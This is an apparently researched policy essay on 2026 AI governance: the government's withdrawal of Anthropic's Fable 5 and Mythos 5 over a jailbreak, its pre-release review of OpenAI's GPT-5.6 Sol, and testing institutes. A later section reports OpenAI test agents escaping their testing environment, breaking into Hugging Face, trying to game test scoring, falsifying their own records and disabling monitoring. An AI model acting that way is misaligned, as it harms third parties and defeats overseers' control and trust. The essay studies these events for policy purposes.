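Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with the administration on this process. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in early July the government was negotiating with AI companies about benchmarks, timelines and who would get access in the United States and abroad. Officials completed the framework by August 1 but kept it from the public. The government has good reason to hide the benchmark itself, since a list of the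 hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But that does not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long they have or how a company can challenge it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who defend computer systems.

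Three days later, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone.

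The letter did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told the company that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer, but it also sells its own models.

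Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only capabilities that other public models also had. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but independent experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis.

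Others blamed Anthropic. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus pointed out that the company had described its product like a munition, and a government eventually believed it (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The officials' decision is easier to defend as a precaution than as a judgment about the evidence. On the third day after release, nobody could be sure that a wider jailbreak would not follow, and the government could reverse the order if none did. But Anthropic had admitted from the start that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, any frontier model could be withdrawn.

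The order also conflicted with the government's own policy. A week earlier, Trump had signed a memorandum demanding that no supplier be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security notes that the government then made Anthropic cut off allies, some of whom were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

On June 26, the Commerce Department let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also increased the number of harmless programming requests that were blocked.

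Beyond the filter, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign engineers to help government testers, and set aside computing power for government research. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the end of the controls to promises about security risks and cooperation, according to DW. The June 2 order made cooperation voluntary, but Anthropic expanded its cooperation while the government was blocking its best products.

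### The delay to Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model, on June 26. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave access to about 20 partners, and the administration approved customers case by case. TechSpot (2026) reports that officials wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

OpenAI described this as a voluntary step. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but in OpenAI's tests it had not built a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of government process becoming the "long-term default", saying that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It agreed to the delay because it expected this to be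 the quickest way to a wide release. Anthropic's best models had been offline for two weeks, so refusing would have been risky.

The Commerce Department's testing center evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials found problems and the company fixed them. He said OpenAI had made "many" changes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026). The administration approved a general release on July 9. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls Sol the first American frontier model to reach the public through a government access process.

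| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export controls after release | A request before release |
| Reason given | A way around Fable's safeguards | Time for intelligence agencies to look for threats |
| Access during the review | Nobody at first, then a few American users of Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
| What the company changed | A new filter, and wider cooperation with the government | "Many" changes, according to Altman |
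| Delay for the general public | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |

The Sol review is probably the better argument for using government experts. They examined the model before millions of people had it, and the developer acted on what they found. But the benefit is hard to judge without published results showing what Sol could do before and after the changes. Claims Journal reports that both companies considered the government's demands excessive for the problems it had identified.

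OpenAI was also talking to the administration about the government taking a share in the company. If the government took one, officials deciding whether to delay a rival's model would have an investment to protect as well as the public, so even an honest decision would look suspicious.

### What unpredictable decisions cost

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Other critics pointed out that it had no published criteria and no appeal. AEI published a similar complaint, that a developer's freedom to release a model increasingly depended on "standards devised in secret". Administrative law gave companies little help, because Congress had exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and court review.

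Unpredictability can also make models less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay would cost a developer $200 million and better safeguards would cost $50 million. If the developer knows what the reviewers want, the safeguards might raise its chance of avoiding the delay from 50 to 90 percent. This would save $80 million on average, so the safeguards are worth buying. If the developer has to guess, they might raise the chance only to 60 percent and save $20 million, so the money would be better spent on lobbying. Developers have other reasons to invest in safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so, but an unclear standard weakens the financial incentive.

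Anthropic proposed a way to make decisions about jailbreaks more predictable, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Developers would score each jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

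By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things. A jailbreak that let a beginner attack many kinds of system with a single prompt would score high on the first three. In June, governments had no agreed way to decide when to act, and they could use such a scale to do so.

But the companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores. Specialists outside the companies should at least check the scoring, and officials should decide what score justifies withdrawing a model, because that is a political choice.

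### The center that tests the models

The Commerce Department's testing body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. The center tests models under agreements with their developers and has no power of its own to demand a model or stop a release.

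CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that calls it "tiny". At Thomas's estimate of $1 million for a good AI engineer, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computing. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, so a specialist who joins the government from a frontier developer may give up four-fifths of their pay. Some will do so out of public spirit or curiosity, but they probably won't stay long.

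The workload is large for such a small body. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. If the releases were evenly spaced and each review took 30 days, CAISSI would have two models under review at any time. With the 90-day reviews in the May draft, it would have had six. Shorter reviews therefore strain the government's resources less and delay companies less, but they leave less time to find subtle problems.

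CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since filled in. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

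On November 8, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who withheld their names for fear of repercussions for current staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from The Information. According to that account, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help run the center about six months earlier.

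Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought the change could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen. Testers who work near the president have a better chance of getting a warning heard, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a reassuring result came from the testers or from their superiors. That is a good reason to publish at least a summary of the results, especially since the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' September accord.

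### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more resources than CAISI but no power to stop a release. The British government founded it in 2023 as a research body, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute has roughly $80 million a year.

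Frontier developers let the institute test their models even though British law does not require it. A company gets free expert testing and can tell customers that a respected outsider has examined its model. But the arrangement works only while companies see a benefit. If the institute found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway, the institute could warn the public or ask ministers to act, but it could not keep the model off the market.

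The institute, the US government and several private organizations helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on the testing, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Three days after the release, the United States barred foreigners from the model, and the ban was broad enough to cover British testers. The American government had therefore had early access to the model and the help of a stronger institute, but it still had no agreed way to turn the testers' findings into a decision.

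### Expert authority and the missing rules

The events of June gave each side of the argument some support. Government specialists, working with a developer, could examine Sol in private and get problems fixed before its general release, which neither customers nor courts could have done in time. A voluntary promise to cooperate might have achieved the same result, but OpenAI made its concessions after seeing the government shut down a rival's models.

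Critics of officials can point to the treatment of Fable. Anthropic lost sales and its customers lost a tool they relied on, while the people who issued the order lost almost nothing. The order may also have protected very little, since a foreign attacker could get the same exploit from Kimi K2.7. The physicist Steven Koonin argues more generally in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) that domestic oversight can hold a country's own developers to account but cannot control what others build. He also doubts that formal safety tests before release would work, because models have too many uses and change too fast.

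But there is little evidence that the government's AI specialists wanted Fable withdrawn. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in reporting this, and the researchers may have reached that view only after the order. If the account is right, though, officials withdrew a model over safeguards that their own specialists rated highly. In that case, the failure had more to do with letting senior officials act without having to explain how they had weighed the experts' evidence than with giving experts authority.

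The companies wanted clearer rules. Two days before the order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. After the order, Anthropic asked for a process set in law that applied equally to every frontier developer, and OpenAI wanted one it could plan around.

A law with a fixed technical threshold might have failed in a different way, as California's computing threshold did. Rules of procedure last longer than technical thresholds, and Congress could write a law that names the official who decides, requires written reasons and a comparison with models already on the market, and gives the developer a quick appeal. In an emergency, the official could act first and give reasons within a few days. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have withdrawn Fable on June 12, but it would soon have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than the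 models it left on sale.

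## The OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in: what each kind of rule did

Federal officials spent June 2026 arguing over models that companies wanted to sell. The next month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The damage was limited, but almost every kind of institution that might govern AI developers had to respond.

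OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and it intended each agent to work alone, without direct access to the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest. The government had cleared Sol for general release on July 9, two days before the attack peaked.

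The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also entered four accounts on other companies' services.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

On July 4, a week before the height of the attack, heavy activity by agents made one of OpenAI's internal systems fail. The security team began investigating the next day. OpenAI paused some tests while it dealt with a weakness that had let agents take control of the system, then approved a restart on July 7. Nobody outside the company had a similar chance to prevent the break-in. It isn't clear whether the people who approved the restart thought the repair was enough or knowingly took a risk.

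In September the New York Times reported on warnings from OpenAI staff. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped their testing environment. If a safety team had objected to the restart and been overruled, Braithwaite's scheme would have required the team's director to tell a government agency, which SB 53 does not require.

OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company noticed it only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. This is compatible with OpenAI's announcement, in which the company credits its own security team with finding the activity but acknowledges that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies made contact.

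Hugging Face, the victim, also told the public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure until July 19. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the system that broke into Hugging Face was its own. The FBI was already involved by then, so OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that a developer will volunteer bad news.

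In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had good reason not to block hacking during a hacking test, but alerting a human would not have spoiled the results. OpenAI had built a protection for its commercial products and left it off during a test that put strangers at risk. The earlier worked model predicts this behavior from a company that bears only a small share of the harm.

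In August, while preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models and overhaul its research and training systems. No court or regulator had forced it to do so. Investors and customers may have influenced the decision, and so may the state attorneys general who were already writing to the company.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done, according to Fortune (2026). Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, once because they had pointed out gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

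This access led METR to a different explanation of the attack. OpenAI had announced in July that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. A company that thinks its models were stealing answers will guard the answers more closely, but that would not have removed these agents' main reason for attacking.

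OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It chose the dates the investigators could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the arrangement. METR states that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, lists what the agreement excluded: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the agents had compromised its security, and whether its repairs would work. A regulator would ask these questions first. The investigators also couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away after the attack.

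METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to search the enormous record. It relied heavily on Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

METR also disclosed that its staff worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR needs developers' permission to investigate, much as the factory auditors in Gujarat needed their clients' money, and either kind of dependence can influence even honest people.

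METR had argued in late July that companies should keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers should ideally investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, offers a model. It can demand evidence, choose its own questions and publish without an airline's consent, but it cannot fine anyone. A similar board for AI would need staff like METR's and legal powers that METR lacks.

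### The dismissal of three safety researchers

METR also depended on OpenAI employees willing to answer its questions. By October 2, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an internal investigation into their handling of sensitive information, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

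OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

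OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three researchers had broken clear policies. It denied dismissing them over safety or for speaking out, but it did not explain publicly what they had shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about disclosure, and a safety researcher can break those rules with good intentions.

The dismissals may do harm even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who is unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator will now probably say less. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. This matters for the September accord, in which six companies promised to hire external auditors, because auditors learn a great deal from conversations that are never written down.

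SB 53 would offer limited help. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, even when the developer has invited it in. Legislators could extend the protection to conversations with an approved auditor or investigator, and let companies keep their rules against sharing secrets with anyone else.

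### Laws written for released models

Most of the rules governments had adopted by July 2026 take effect when a developer releases a model. The federal review of Sol, for example, concerned what customers could do with it. OpenAI had no plan to release the research model behind most of the attack, so that model would never have reached the release stage. Developers can use such a model for months in their own research, and the people it might harm have no way of knowing it exists.

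SB 53 does cover some internal use. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from models it uses in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments. But the law's incident-reporting duty is much narrower and mostly leaves out a break-in like this one.

The state's best argument would be that the agents deceived their developer, which can count as a reportable incident. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the cases it evaluated, but they were usually trying to fool an automatic scoring system and rarely seemed to be trying to mislead people. The state would also have to show that the agents' behavior revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and that the model had passed the law's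 computing threshold.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European AI Office, but the AI Act's research exemption may mean that it did not have to. The exemption fits the research model fairly well, unless OpenAI used that model to help build models for sale, which METR was not allowed to investigate. It fits Sol less well, because OpenAI had released Sol before the attack peaked. OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

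In July the AI Office could do little except receive the report, because it did not yet have enforcement powers. Officials will probably have to decide what the exemption means before they can impose a fine.

### The lawsuits

State attorneys general did not need a new AI law to investigate. In August a group of states wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. California served its own on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

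California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on two broad laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Neither requires the state to prove that a model passed a computing threshold or that anyone released it.

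Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also accuses the company of obstructing the inquiry. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the investigators OpenAI had invited saw far more technical evidence than those with legal power to demand it. However, the state could ask about every incident, not only the one METR could ask about.

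OpenAI answered that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson points to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and promises to keep working with the attorney general. The comparison with other labs is a fair point about blame, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

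California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, about the value of METR's free computing. But judges can count violations very differently in deception cases. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting individual pieces of misleading marketing for a medical implant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more than the penalties.

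Bonta has asked for an order that would make OpenAI change its practices. A judge would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, probably after hearing from rival experts. Such an order could bind OpenAI much more tightly than SB 53 does, but nuisance cases can take many years. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. In early December, California's suit was less than three weeks old, and no ruling on its claims was publicly known. The class action over the break-in was also pending.

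The suit may discourage the openness that California wants. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and a research report the company published a month later on how hard capable models are to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the use of the crash investigation board's reports in lawsuits for damages, while still allowing the use of the underlying facts.

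### What a contract could have done

Hugging Face could not have bargained with OpenAI over a test it did not know about. OpenAI publishes some models on the platform, so it has presumably accepted the site's ordinary terms. But a company hardly needs a contract to forbid hacking, because federal law already lets victims of computer break-ins sue in many cases. That law requires intentional access, however, and a developer can argue that nobody at the company intended what its agents did.

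A contract could remove that defense. Hugging Face could require every company with an account to pay for damage its agents cause, whatever its staff intended. OpenAI might accept this to keep using the platform, but a developer without an account would owe nothing under the contract. The customers whose data the agents reached would still have to rely on their own agreements with Hugging Face or on general law.

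Hugging Face chose to cooperate with OpenAI after the attack. OpenAI gave it special access to models for cyber defense, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, gave a friendly quote for OpenAI's announcement. This may have been sensible for a company that works with many AI developers, but two companies that need each other are unlikely to enforce the public's interest.

California's conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 worked something like a contract. The state's attorney general announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The concessions let a safety committee halt releases, but that power was of little use against a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI did give the committee oversight of its review after the attack.

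### Information, costs and timing

| Institution | Information it produced | Cost it could impose | Action before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own account and a technical report | Slower research | Paused tests, then restarted them |
| METR and Redwood | What the agents did that week, and why | None | None |
| EU AI Office | Answers it has not published | Large fines, if the Act applies | None, and no enforcement powers yet |
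| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk | Up to $1 million per violation, if it applies | A duty to plan for risks from internal use |
| State attorneys general and courts | The alleged count of more than 80 incidents | Penalties, lost profits and court orders | None |
| Contract with Hugging Face | None | Damages, if its terms covered the attack | None |

Only OpenAI knew enough and had the opportunity to act in time, but its pause did not prevent the attack. That doesn't prove that companies' internal controls generally fail. Outsiders rarely hear about a test that a security team stopped, so any study of a famous accident will make prevention look less effective than it is.

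Faster reporting might have given someone outside OpenAI time to intervene. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the security failure it began investigating on July 5, the law's usual 15-day limit would have made the report due by July 20, after the attack was over. New York's 72-hour limit would have made it due by July 8, three days before most of the agents joined in. An official would then have had three days to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests again, or order it to stop if the law gave officials that power.
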